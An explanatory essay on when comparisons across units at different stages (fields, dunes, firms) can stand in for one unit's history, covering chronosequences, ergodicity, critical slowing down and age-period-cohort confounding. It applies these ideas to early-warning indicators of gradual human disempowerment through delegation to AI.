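# When Units at Different Stages Can Stand In for One Unit's History: Space-for-Time Substitution, Ergodicity and Cross-Sectional Early Warnings

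## Why warnings are sought by comparing units at one moment

Space-for-time substitution is a way of learning how something changes over time by comparing many examples of it at a single moment. A forester who cannot wait two centuries for a wood to mature can compare woods that are ten, fifty and two hundred years old and treat them as stages of one history. The name comes from ecology, but psychologists do much the same when they apply a finding about groups to one patient, as do economists when they use rich countries to predict the future of poor ones. Each thing observed, such as a site, person, firm or country, is a *unit*. Observations of many units at one moment make up a *cross-section*, and the path of one unit through time is its *trajectory*. Space-for-time substitution uses a cross-section to infer trajectories, which is risky because differences between units may not match the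 changes within any one unit.

People accept the risk when they lack long records, and records of delegation to AI are very short. Delegation to AI means handing tasks or decisions that people performed to AI systems. A firm that lets an AI agent negotiate and sign a contract delegates far more than a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check one clause. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a running study of how people use the company's Claude models, tracks one measure of delegation, the share of "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a complete task. That share had risen from 27 to 39 percent by the September 2025 edition. Anthropic (2026) later added a measure of how much autonomy users give the model.

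The search for warnings comes from a worry called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over economies, states and culture in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They reason that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI replaces human labor and thought, that dependence weakens, and so do explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. Competition pushes firms to delegate to AI even where their managers would prefer not to, and people's loss of influence in the economy reduces their influence in politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible, and they call for metrics, early-warning indicators and thresholds. Others dispute the thesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),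 for example, criticizes the mechanisms that such gradual scenarios assume.

An indicator needs data, and the US series on AI adoption provides little. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, describes the fortnightly business survey in which the Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in "any of its business functions", and reported adoption in manufacturing jumped by 159 percent between the old series and the new one. Anyone reading a trend across that break has to correct for the change. The record for any single firm is even shorter, because the Bureau draws a new sample every year and each firm in it receives only four or five questionnaires. The question also covers only whether a firm used AI, not how much it delegated. AI companies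 have changed their measurements too. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a higher sampling rate and a new classifier of what each conversation produces.

Data on many units at one moment are much easier to get than a long history of one unit. About 20,000 firms answered each round of the Census survey in late 2025. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18 percent of US firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, and large firms and knowledge-intensive sectors were well ahead. Anthropic publishes usage figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. With so many units at visibly different stages, it is tempting to treat the advanced ones as a preview of the rest. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon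 and colleagues (2026) openly make this space-for-time substitution, with a single company as the late-stage unit. They report that by August interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees did, and they suggest that the company "could be a leading indicator" for the wider economy.

### Fields of different ages

Suppose that farmers in one district abandoned one field five years ago, another twenty years ago and another eighty years ago. An ecologist visits all three in one summer and finds weeds and grasses on the youngest, pines on the next and oaks on the oldest. The ecologist would naturally infer that grass gives way to pine and pine to oak, and predict that pines will cover the youngest field in about fifteen years. Ecologists call such a set of sites a *chronosequence*, meaning that the sites differ in age since a common kind of starting event, in this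 case the last harvest. Measuring the same field again fifteen years later is called a *resurvey*, and it can show that the prediction was wrong.

The prediction depends on an assumption that Johnson and Miyanishi (2008) state strictly in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession*. The sites must differ only in age, and each must have had the same history of soil, climate, plants and animals. Each site will then have repeated the sequence of every older site up to its own present age. If farmers gave up their worst land first, the oldest field had poorer soil from the start, and its oaks may be there more because of the soil than because eighty years have passed.

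Johnson and Miyanishi compare the assumption to the one behind a static life table, which uses the ages of a population at one date as a survival curve. If a town has half as many people aged sixty as aged twenty, the table implies that half of all twenty-year-olds die before sixty. That follows only if both groups began with the same number of births, death rates have stayed the same and nobody moved in or out. A baby boom twenty years ago could produce the same count without any deaths.

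Ecologists run this risk because they cannot answer some questions any other way. Walker, Wardle and colleagues (2010) note in *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development* that few studies based on direct observation last longer than several decades, while plants can take centuries to thousands of years to colonize bare lava and soils can develop for millions of years. Delegation to AI, by contrast, may move fast enough for one person to watch all of it, but nobody has yet seen it run its course, and a warning is useless if it comes afterwards.

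### A ball in a bowl that grows shallower

The best-known general method for detecting a warning comes from the mathematics of systems that can change suddenly. The present state of a lake, a patient or an economy can be represented by the position of a ball in a bowl, and the slope of the bowl represents whatever pushes that state back to normal after a disturbance. In a deep bowl, a knock sends the ball a little way up the side and it rolls straight back. If conditions slowly worsen, the bowl grows shallower, so the same knock sends the ball further and it takes longer to return. Eventually the bowl is so shallow that a small knock sends the ball over the rim into a neighboring bowl, from which it does not easily come back. This slowing of recovery before certain kinds of tipping point is called *critical slowing down*.

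Outside a laboratory, few researchers can knock a system on purpose and time its recovery. They rely on the small random knocks that reach every system anyway and look for traces of slowing in the ordinary fluctuations. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) gives the usual minimal model:

$$X_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + \epsilon_t$$

$X_t$ is the ball's distance from the bottom of the bowl at measurement $t$, $\epsilon_t$ is a new random knock, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance that remains at the next measurement. In a steep bowl, $\alpha$ is near 0 because the ball has almost returned to the bottom by then, while in a nearly flat bowl it is near 1.

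Two statistics follow from the model. *Autocorrelation* is how closely a measurement resembles the one before it in the same unit, and in this model it equals $\alpha$. A sluggish system is still today roughly where it was yesterday. Variance, the spread of the fluctuations, rises because old knocks have not died away when new ones arrive, so they pile up. If the knocks have variance $\sigma^2$ and the fluctuations have settled to a steady variance $V$, then $V$ must equal the part carried over plus the part newly added, $V = \alpha^2 V + \sigma^2$, which gives

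$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a disturbance halves in one interval and the variance is about $1.3\,\sigma^2$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it takes between six and seven intervals to halve and the variance is about $5.3\,\sigma^2$, about four times as large, although the disturbances are no stronger. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the same result in continuous time, where autocorrelation tends to one and variance grows without limit as the recovery rate falls to zero. A rise in either statistic is called an *early warning signal*.

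The warning signal is a rise in variance and autocorrelation within one system over time. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, illustrate it with a person who normally feels mildly anxious after stressful social encounters. As the person's stability weakens, each encounter causes more distress than the last (rising variance), and the restlessness lasts through the day (rising autocorrelation). Helmich and colleagues argue that a single estimate from each of many people cannot reveal critical slowing down. An autocorrelation of 0.7 is alarming if the person's was 0.4 last year, but it may reflect temperament if it has always been 0.7.

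Detecting a rise in $\alpha$ takes many measurements. The standard error of an estimated $\alpha$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)/n}$ for $n$ readings. If the true $\alpha$ is 0.5 over the first twenty-five of fifty readings and 0.7 over the last twenty-five, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.22, larger than the rise itself. The fortnightly US survey produced about fifty readings for the whole country before its wording changed, and four or five per firm are far too few. Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, observe that long continuous series can be too expensive or impossible to collect. They propose short, dense bursts of measurement separated by gaps, which cost less but still require going back to the same unit.

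Even a perfect record would miss some changes. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some sudden shifts come with no slowing down beforehand, and that slowing down also occurs where no sudden shift follows. A large outside shock can throw the ball out of a deep bowl, or the bowl can slide sideways, carrying the ball with it, without growing shallower. The sliding bowl matters for gradual disempowerment. Mutual reinforcement between economy, state and culture could create the kind of rim the theory requires, but a steady drift with no rim would also fit the thesis, and critical slowing down gives no reason to expect a warning of such a drift.

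### Two uses of a cross-section

An analyst who has a cross-section of firms or countries but no long record for any one of them can use the cross-section in two separate ways.

One is to infer a typical path by putting the units in order of stage and reading that order as a trajectory, as the ecologist did with the fields. This requires the units to have started alike and to follow the same process, which must not have changed between the early starters and the late ones. A field abandoned today must meet the same climate, seeds and browsing deer as one abandoned eighty years ago. The path need not include a tipping point.

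The other use is to rank units by how near they are to a sudden change. The analyst estimates how quickly each unit recovers and takes the slowest to be the closest to such a change. The "one moment" must then be a short period, because autocorrelation can't be calculated from a single reading. The analyst needs a short run of measurements from each unit, or a record of its recovery from a disturbance. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* explains why the time a system takes to recover from a small disturbance may indicate how close it is to a catastrophic shift. *Opportunities to Improve Resilience in Animal Breeding Programs* applies a related idea to livestock. It treats an autocorrelation near zero as a sign that an animal is little affected by disturbances or recovers from them quickly, and a value toward one as a sign of slow recovery, though the purpose is to breed more resilient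 animals, not to predict a collapse.

Ranking does not require a shared history. The fields could have had entirely different pasts and be heading for different futures. What it does require is that a given speed of recovery correspond to the same distance from the edge in every unit, and a simple model shows how much that asks. Let a system change at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \gamma\,(x-a)(x-b), \qquad a < b,$$

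with the bottom of the bowl at $a$ and the rim at $b$. Small disturbances then die away at the rate $\gamma(b-a)$, where $b-a$ is the distance to the rim and $\gamma$ sets how fast the system moves in general. In one unit with a fixed $\gamma$, slower recovery can only mean that the rim has come closer. Between units it need not. A fast-moving firm with $\gamma = 1$ and a rim 0.2 away recovers at the rate 0.2, and so does a ponderous one with $\gamma = 0.2$ and a rim 1.0 away. Their autocorrelations are identical, yet one of them has five times as much room. Variance is a worse guide still, since it also depends on $\sigma^2$, and some units simply live in rougher surroundings.

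A government that took gradual disempowerment seriously would want to know both where countries that delegate more tend to end up and which of them is closest to a point of no return. Evidence that supports an answer to one question may have no bearing on the other.

Researchers hold three main views on when to trust such comparisons. The first, held by Walker and colleagues among others, is that units of different ages can show change over time if independent evidence links the younger units to the older ones. The second, strongest in psychology, is that each unit must be followed separately because few processes are *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, one unit's average over time equals the average over many units at one time. The third view is that relations between units can match relations within a unit once the analyst has identified, checked and accounted for specific differences.

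## What must hold for many units to describe one unit's path

Psychologists who insist on following each person separately took the word *ergodic* from the physics of gases. A pressure gauge averages the impacts of molecules over time, so its reading is a time average for one gas. The theory of gases instead averages over all the states the gas could be in. Ludwig Boltzmann justified equating the two averages with a hypothesis about how a gas moves through its possible states, and Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest later replaced it with a weaker "quasi-ergodic" hypothesis. According to *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, the problem of justifying this step was about sixty years old when John von Neumann and George Birkhoff published their theorems on it in 1931 and 1932.

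Birkhoff's theorem applies to a system whose rule of motion leaves the overall distribution of its states unchanged. From almost any starting state, the average of a measurement over time settles to a limit. If the system is also ergodic, that limit is the same for almost every start and equals the average over all states. Separate compartments would prevent this, since a system that can never leave one half of its possible states averages over that half only. Stefanovska (2026), in *Temporal organization in living systems*, gives the definition in a form equivalent to

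$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T A(x(t))\,dt=\int A(x)\,d\mu(x).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the system at time $t$, $A$ is the quantity of interest, $T$ is the length of the record and $\mu$ gives the probability of each state. If many units behave like independent copies of the system, the right-hand side is the average over units at one moment.

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet that has 100 people in the rows and 100 occasions in the columns. In an ergodic process, any statistic, such as the average or standard deviation, is the same down a column as along a row. This is a strict requirement. If 20 percent of a population smoked and smoking were ergodic, everyone would be a smoker for 20 percent of their life.

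Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, turns the theorem into two requirements for psychology, stated for processes with normally distributed values. The first is stationarity, which means that a person's mean level stays constant, there are no cycles, and the dependence between two measurements varies only with the time between them. The second is homogeneity, which means that every person follows exactly the same dynamic model. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, start from the same two criteria when they compare six sets of repeated measurements.

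Homogeneity requires units to have the same averages as well as the same responses. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a researcher whose diary study shows that a drink lowers anxiety by the same amount in everybody. The researcher then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that the people who drank more are more anxious. Everyone reacts to alcohol identically, but people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are, and these differences alone violate homogeneity.

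Stationarity fails whenever a unit develops. A student learning calculus will probably be more frustrated in the first week than in the tenth, so the answer depends on when the researcher asks. Hamaker and Schuurman accept that some processes are roughly stationary over a limited period, and analysts assume this when they calculate a warning statistic in a moving window. Molenaar points out that learning, development and adaptation generally involve growth or decline and are therefore almost never ergodic. The same applies to delegation to AI if it is growing.

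Results across people can be lawfully related to results within a person even without ergodicity, so Molenaar's conclusion that no such relation exists is too strong as a general rule.

### One curve for every unit

Suppose every firm starts by delegating none of a task to AI, then delegates another 10 percentage points each year. In 2026, firms that adopted AI one, two and three years earlier delegate 10, 20 and 30 percent, an average of 20. In 2027 the same firms average 30. The process is not ergodic, because the average over firms depends on the year and the average over one firm's history depends on how long that history is. Yet ordering the firms in 2026 by years since adoption shows the exact path that each of them follows.

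What makes the reading correct is that all the firms share one curve. If $s_i$ is the date when unit $i$ started and $t$ is the calendar date, the condition is

$$y_i(t)=f(t-s_i),$$

with the same function $f$ for every unit. Only age, $t-s_i$, enters the formula. A unit that starts later follows the same path later, and the calendar date makes no difference of its own. Homogeneity survives in the single $f$, but the unit itself is free to change. The requirement that things stay constant over time now applies to the curve.

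Geomorphologists, who compare slopes and rivers of different ages, long called their version of this step "ergodic". Notes for the University of Regina's *Geography 423* explain that this use departs from the formal concept, which concerned averages and was never meant to turn a spatial pattern into a sequence. Names such as "space-for-time substitution" came into use for that reason. Much of the argument over whether chronosequences are "ergodic" is therefore beside the point, because a chronosequence of developing sites is never ergodic but can still correctly describe how a single site develops.

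In the static life table, which Johnson and Miyanishi use as a comparison, each unit also changes while the curve stays constant. Everybody in a town ages, so no single life is stationary, but the counts by age can still trace out survival. Let $B(t)$ be the number of births in year $t$ and $\ell(x)$ the share of people who survive to age $x$. With constant death rates and no migration, the number aged $x$ in year $t$ is $B(t-x)\,\ell(x)$. Dividing this by the number of newborns gives $\ell(x)$ only if $B$ has not changed. Suppose births had grown by 2 percent a year for sixty years and nobody had died before sixty. Newborns would outnumber sixty-year-olds by 3.3 to one, and the table would wrongly show 70 percent of people dying before sixty.

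The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If 100 firms adopted it in 2023, another 200 in 2024 and another 400 in 2025, and all still use it, counting them in 2026 by years since adoption would make it look as though half of adopters give up every year.

The analyst also has to decide when a unit's age begins. *How Can We Learn About Developmental Processes From Cross-Sectional Studies*, an article on psychiatric research, lists the choice of time scale among the main factors in how well a cross-section stands in for a longitudinal study. A firm's age could be counted from its first chatbot subscription or from the day it first let an agent act without approval. Two firms might fall on the same curve if age is counted from the first unapproved action, but lie far apart if it is counted from the first subscription.

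Real units never follow a curve exactly, so researchers rely on a weaker condition, that the *average* at each age is the same whatever the start date. This lets them recover an average path, which may resemble no unit's actual path. Suppose that each firm delegates nothing until the day it hands over the whole task, and that in every group of ten firms with the same start date, one switches in the first year, another in the second and so on. The average by age climbs steadily by 10 points a year, even though each firm jumps from 0 to 100. A researcher looking for tipping points in the averages would find none, although every firm had gone through one.

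*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of mismatch in pace along a common course as one source of non-ergodicity in children's intellectual development, and different routes to the same end state as another. One of its four longitudinal studies tested children in three annual waves, starting when they were roughly six to eleven years old. The group results showed highly stable relations among the abilities, but did not reveal that the children who changed broadly in the first year were not the ones who changed broadly in the second.

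### Age, start date and calendar date

How far a cross-section can mislead is easiest to work out with straight lines. Call the years since a unit started its *age*, the calendar date the *period* and the start date the *cohort*. Suppose that each adds a constant amount per year to the outcome $y$:

$$y=a\cdot\text{age}+p\cdot\text{period}+c\cdot\text{cohort},\qquad \text{period}=\text{cohort}+\text{age}.$$

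At one date the period is the same for every unit, and a unit that is a year older must have started a year earlier. Moving from the younger unit to the older one adds $a$ and takes away $c$, so the slope across units is $a-c$. Following one unit for a year leaves its cohort unchanged but adds a year to both its age and the calendar, so the slope within the unit is $a+p$. The slopes agree only if

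$$a-c=a+p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p+c=0.$$

The sum $p+c$ is the difference, at the same age, between a unit and one that started a year earlier. At age three, for example, the later starter belongs to a later cohort, which adds $c$, and has reached that age a year later on the calendar, which adds $p$. If the sum is zero, units of equal age look alike whenever they started, which is the common-curve condition. The error in the cross-sectional slope equals this difference.

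Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, derive the same two slopes and warn that neither is the effect of age, because a cross-section mixes age with cohort and a study that follows one cohort mixes age with period.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Three firms adopted AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 they delegate 30, 28 and 26 percent of some task. An analyst who has only the 2026 figures sees that each extra year of experience goes with 2 more points, and predicts that the newest firm will reach 30 percent in 2028. The full history of the three firms is this:

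| Firm adopted AI in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | – | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| 2025 | – | – | 16 | 26 |

Each firm gains 10 points a year, five times the cross-sectional estimate, and if that trend continues the newest firm will reach 46 percent in 2028. One earlier survey would have been enough to reveal the problem. The one-year-old firm in 2025 delegated 18 percent and the one-year-old firm in 2026 delegated 26 percent, so $p+c$ is 8, not zero.

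The numbers come from a rule in which late starters have a head start, $y=10\cdot\text{age}+8\cdot\text{cohort}$, with the cohorts numbered 0, 1 and 2. Experience is worth 10 points a year, and each new firm begins 8 points above where the previous one began. But cohort equals period minus age, so the rule can also take the form

$$y=2\cdot\text{age}+8\cdot\text{period},$$

with 2023 as period 0. In this version nobody has a head start. Experience is worth only 2 points a year, and something that reaches all firms at once, such as better models, lifts each of them by another 8. Both rules reproduce every number in the table, and a longer table would not separate them. Fosse and Winship state the general result: add any number $\nu$ to $a$ and to $c$, subtract it from $p$, and the model fits exactly as well as before. Taking $\nu=-8$ turns the head-start rule into the shared-lift rule. With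 $\nu=-10$, experience has no effect at all.

The two rules predict the same figures as long as all the trends continue, so the ambiguity does not matter for simple forecasting. Their predictions differ once a trend changes. If models stopped improving at the end of 2026, firms would keep gaining 10 points a year under the head-start rule but only 2 under the shared-lift rule. Because the table cannot distinguish between the rules, it cannot show whether slower progress in AI would slow delegation.

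Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible answers. In the example, $a+p=10$ and $p+c=8$. If an analyst assumes that experience, calendar time and a later start never reduce delegation, then $p$ lies between 0 and 8, so a year of experience adds between 2 and 10 points. Fosse and Winship recommend bounds of this kind over methods that get one exact answer from an assumption nobody can defend. They also suggest measuring the causes that the dates stand in for, which here might mean recording how capable each firm's model was. The ambiguity affects only the straight-line trends. A sudden jump in one calendar year still shows up in that year, whatever the firms' ages, but detecting it takes several years of data rather than a single cross-section.

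The error can also run the other way. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, used survey data from the 1970s to the 2010s to examine how strongly Americans identify with a political party. Attachment rose strongly as each cohort aged, but later cohorts were much less attached than earlier ones had been at the same age, so $p+c$ is negative. A survey from one year would exaggerate how much attachment grows with age, because its older respondents also come from more partisan cohorts.

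### Five ways the condition fails

Units can depart from the common curve because they started under different conditions, because of when they started, or because a change affected all of them at once. The sample can also be misleading because some units have dropped out, and units can alter one another's paths.

Different starting conditions distort the inferred path most when they correlate with age. At Glacier Bay in Alaska, ecologists had treated sites that the ice uncovered at different dates as stages from alder thicket to spruce forest. Johnson and Miyanishi describe later work that measured how far each site was from surviving spruce forest when the ice left it. The three oldest sites were 1.2 to 4 kilometers away, and the younger ones 7.5 to 34. Spruce soon took over the oldest sites, while plants whose seeds travel better, such as willow and alder, established first on the younger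 ones. If distance had been unrelated to age, it would have added scatter to the trend with age without biasing it. The same problem arises if firms with well-organized digital records adopt AI first, because their records may explain a lead over later adopters that seems to come from experience with AI. An analyst who has measured the records can at least compare firms with similar ones.

No such comparison is possible for a cohort effect. At any one date, all units that started in the same year are the same age, so we cannot vary age while holding the start date fixed. The start date can matter for accidental reasons. According to Johnson and Miyanishi, factors such as the weather in the year of abandonment, the season and the last crop could explain the differences in how abandoned fields in New Jersey developed. A firm that adopted AI in 2023 built its routines around a chatbot that answered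 questions, while one that started in 2025 could begin with agents that carry out whole tasks and skip the chatbot stage.

Cohort effects can also change an aggregate even when no unit changes. Fosse and Winship credit this insight to the demographer Norman Ryder, who argued in 1965 that a society can change simply because new generations with different characteristics replace old ones. A country's average level of delegation could likewise rise every year because new firms delegate more than the ones they replace, even if no existing firm delegates more than before. A policy aimed at firms that gradually become dependent would then not address the cause of the rise.

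A cross-section may show no trace of period effects, because the slope across units, $a-c$, does not contain $p$. If a better model lifts every firm by 8 points in a year, the differences between firms stay the same, and an analyst who looks only at those differences will miss the largest cause of change. Johnson and Miyanishi cite a small bog in Michigan where the vegetation switched back and forth between low shrubs and forest as the weather changed the water level, with little influence from the bog's age.

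A change that affects some units more than others can be mistaken for a stage of development. In a row of dune ponds near the southern end of Lake Michigan, the oldest were full of cattails and the youngest had submerged and floating plants, which looked like a slow natural progression. But pollen in the sediment of a 3,000-year-old pond showed that the cattails had arrived only in the last 150 years, after people disturbed the area.

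The fourth failure occurs when some units disappear before they can be counted. An ecologist who wants to study fields abandoned eighty years ago can visit only those that nobody has since plowed or built on. In a hypothetical example with firms, 100 cautious firms adopt AI each year and delegate 10 percent of a task to it, while 100 bold firms adopt it and delegate 50 percent. No firm ever changes its level, but half of the remaining cautious firms drop AI each year. Average delegation is 30 percent among new adopters, about 37 percent among firms that adopted a year ago, and 42 percent among those that adopted two years ago. In a cross-section of current users, delegation therefore appears to rise with experience, but only because cautious firms have left. Including the firms that dropped AI would correct this, so lists of past adopters are as valuable as surveys of current ones.

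The last failure arises because units are seldom independent. Johnson and Miyanishi note that the plants growing in neighboring fields when a farmer stops cultivating affect which seeds arrive. A field abandoned among working farms receives mostly weed seeds, but one abandoned after its neighbors have become woodland receives tree seeds from the start. Older fields thus change the path of younger ones, and firms often affect each other in the same way. The first firm to let an agent handle purchasing has nobody to imitate, while the hundredth can copy a working arrangement or may have to follow because its competitors' costs have fallen. The function $f(\text{age})$ then becomes a function of both age and how many others have already started. Surveying more firms does not remove the problem, because the early starters have already changed the conditions that every late starter faces.

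## The case for reading change over time from sites of different ages

Ecologists who defend chronosequences accept that all of these failures happen. Walker and colleagues, who wrote partly in reply to Johnson and Miyanishi, agree that misused chronosequences have misled the field. They argue only that some sets of sites follow a common path closely enough to stand in for one site's history, and that independent evidence can show which ones.

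### Changes too slow to watch

The dunes at Cooloola, in eastern Australia, differ in age by hundreds of thousands of years. Up to an age of about 250,000 years, older dunes have more carbon and nutrients in the soil and more forest biomass. Over the next 350,000 years or so the trend reverses, as nutrients leach to a depth of 20 meters and the forest becomes less productive. Ecologists call such a decline *retrogression* and have documented it in many climates. It contradicts the older view that vegetation eventually reaches a "climax" that replaces itself indefinitely. Repeated surveys could not have corrected that view, because the decline takes longer than modern humans have existed.

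Soil chemistry gives a separate reason to expect dunes to become less fertile with age. As soil ages, its phosphorus turns into forms that plants cannot easily take up, and water carries some nutrients below the reach of roots. On its own, the difference between young and old dunes could also mean that the oldest were infertile from the start.

Experiments can add to this evidence. A volcanic hotspot built the Hawaiian islands one after another, so their order is well known. The surfaces of the island of Hawaii are at most 430,000 years old, while Kauai is about 5.1 million years old. A single tree species, *Metrosideros polymorpha*, dominates the forests, which makes young and old sites easier to compare. Researchers have fertilized sites of different ages to learn how far a shortage of nitrogen or phosphorus limits each one. These experiments measure a cause at each site today, so their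 results hold whether or not the sites share a history. They cannot prove that a young site will come to resemble an old one, but they do test the mechanism that is supposed to cause this change. Walker and colleagues concede that the climate has changed many times during the islands' history and that dust from Asia has added phosphorus, which makes estimates for any particular age less precise.

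Researchers who study much faster processes also depend on space-for-time substitution. According to *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, it is the most common and sometimes the only basis for inference in some groups of organisms, including fish, amphibians and reptiles. *Future scenarios for British biodiversity under climate and land-use change* uses it to project how Britain's mix of species will change.

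But a lack of alternatives does not make an inference sound. Franklin's (1989) chapter on long-term ecological research starts from the premise that short-term approaches can never completely replace direct observation over long periods. Defenders of the method therefore need a way to tell which chronosequences are reliable.

### What makes a set of sites trustworthy

Space-for-time substitution requires that whatever causes the differences between places also causes the changes over time. *The value of space-for-time substitution for studying fine-scale microevolutionary processes* (Wogan and Wang, 2018) distinguishes two forms of the method that rely on this. One compares sites of different ages, as a chronosequence does. The other compares sites of the same age along a gradient, such as from cool to warm, and uses their differences to predict how warming will change any one of them.

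Steward Pickett, an ecologist whose 1989 chapter on the method both sides still cite, warned that unrecognized past events can spoil the comparison. Wogan and Wang found examples of this in genetics. When a city grows around a patch of habitat and isolates the animals in it, they should lose genetic diversity over time, so older patches should hold less. Yet studies of lizards and a bird in Southern California, fire salamanders in Oviedo and great tits in the parks of Barcelona found no relation between a patch's age and its genetic diversity. Some patches were much larger than others, and the great tits were still breeding with birds from nearby forests. After colonization, diversity should instead grow with a population's age. It did in water fleas that had founded populations in Finland over a twenty-year period, but it showed no clear pattern in *Anolis* lizards whose populations came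 from several sources. The method did better where the units were isolated and comparable and had started in the same way.

Walker and colleagues turn this general advice into criteria for plants and soils. They begin with dating the sites and finding independent evidence that links them. For sites that differ by decades, the evidence might come from old maps, people's memories, photographs taken from the same spot or overlapping tree rings. For sites that differ by millennia, it might come from fossils, pollen or the radioactive decay of minerals. Walker and colleagues list all of these together, but evidence that dates a site doesn't necessarily link it to the others. A potassium-argon date shows when a lava flow formed, but not which plants have grown on it since. A pine stump under an oak wood does provide a link, because it shows that the site once had pines.

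The next criterion is that the paths of different sites converge. Suppose two sites differ by $d_0$ when they are new and that the difference is multiplied by $r$ every decade. After $n$ decades it is

$$d_n=d_0\,r^n.$$

If two fields begin 20 percentage points apart in plant cover and $r=0.5$, they are only 1.25 points apart after forty years, and either one is a good guide to the other. If $r=2$, a difference of 2 points grows to 32 in the same time, and a forty-year-old field is a poor guide to what a new one will become. Paths diverge when small chance differences at the start have lasting effects, as when the first species to arrive keeps the others out.

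A single survey cannot establish that sites converge, because convergence is a change over time. Old sites may look alike because they converged, or because developers have built over the unusual ones. Even if sites do converge, the state they converge on can change. If the climate has shifted, today's young fields may all develop into a forest unlike the one now growing on the oldest field.

Sites with few species and few disturbances also make better chronosequences. Two sites will always end up with the same dominant tree if only one species can take over, but only one time in ten if ten species have an equal chance. Floods, moving dunes and other severe disturbances can divert a site from its path, and if nobody knows when they happened, the site's age no longer indicates how far it has developed. Age can also mislead when succession stalls, because a thicket of ferns or vines may hold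 a site at one stage for a long time.

Walker and colleagues combine these criteria into ratings. They rate chronosequences as very useful where paths converge predictably, still useful where paths converge unpredictably or diverge predictably, and not useful where paths diverge unpredictably. For plant succession in places with many species and severe or frequent disturbance, they rate the method as potentially misleading. The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, not scores from resurveys, and the reviewers warn that no categorical rule is possible.

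Glacier Bay, where the supposed sequence from alder to spruce was wrong for some sites, shows how the defenders apply their criteria. Permanent plots that the ecologist William Cooper set up early in the twentieth century have confirmed the first stages of the sequence. Walker and colleagues keep those stages but give up the claim that alder always comes before spruce. They argue that this error hardly matters for studying the soil over several thousand years, as long as all the sites eventually become spruce forest. Even here, the argument depends on a convergence that they describe as likely but not directly observed.

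### Which measurements carry over

A set of sites can be a better guide to some variables than to others. Walker and colleagues place more trust in plant cover, the number of species (*species richness*), vegetation structure and the build-up of soil organic matter than in which species are present (*species composition*) or how abundant each one is. They cite Myster and Malahy's work on pastures in Puerto Rico, where total cover and species richness converged over time but composition and abundance showed no such trend.

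Totals might be more predictable than their parts because plants compete for the same ground, so one species can fill the space that another leaves without changing the total. For example, one grass might cover 60 percent of a field and another 30 percent, with the proportions reversed in the neighboring field. Both fields would have two species and 90 percent total cover, even though the abundance of each grass would differ by a factor of two.

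A resurvey can test this separately for each variable. If a variable changes between the two visits by as much as predicted from the first survey, then $p+c$, the error in the cross-sectional slope, was close to zero for that variable during those years.

Foster and Tilman (2000), in *Dynamic and static views of succession*, ran such a test on 19 abandoned fields at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, surveyed in 1983 and again in 1997. The 1983 data accurately predicted many of the changes in species abundance but predicted changes in species richness poorly. Foster and Tilman concluded that the chronosequence was a valid guide to the basic patterns of succession.

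According to Knops, Brassil and Miles, farmers abandoned the 19 Cedar Creek fields between 1927 and 1982, so the fields were between 1 and 56 years old at the first survey. By the second survey, any field that had been older than 42 at the first was beyond the range of the original curve. Succession was slower in older fields by all four of Foster and Tilman's measures, including species turnover and the change in native plant cover. Predicting little change in an old field is therefore fairly safe, so success in the young fields counts for more.

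Rolo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *Validating space‐for‐time substitution in a new‐growth coastal dune forest*, studied seven sites in South Africa where forest was growing back after mining. The sites had similar physical conditions and were between 1 and 24 years old in 2001. The researchers surveyed the saplings and adult trees in 2001, 2005 and 2010. The later surveys matched the space-for-time predictions for species richness, species turnover and the diversity of the trees' functional traits, but not for species composition.

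These sites come close to what the method requires. Each began with the same kind of event at a known date, and the mining company reshaped the dunes and replaced the topsoil before leaving the forest to develop. The variables that passed may also have been easy to predict. A site with very few trees in its first year is almost certain to gain species, so correctly predicting that richness will rise is weaker evidence than correctly predicting which species will arrive.

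The dune forest results fit Walker and colleagues' list, since richness carried over and composition did not. The Cedar Creek results do not fit, because the abundance of individual species, which Walker and colleagues consider less reliable, was often predictable there, while richness, which they consider more reliable, was not. They still cite the Cedar Creek study as support for using chronosequences to study short-term change, without discussing this mismatch.

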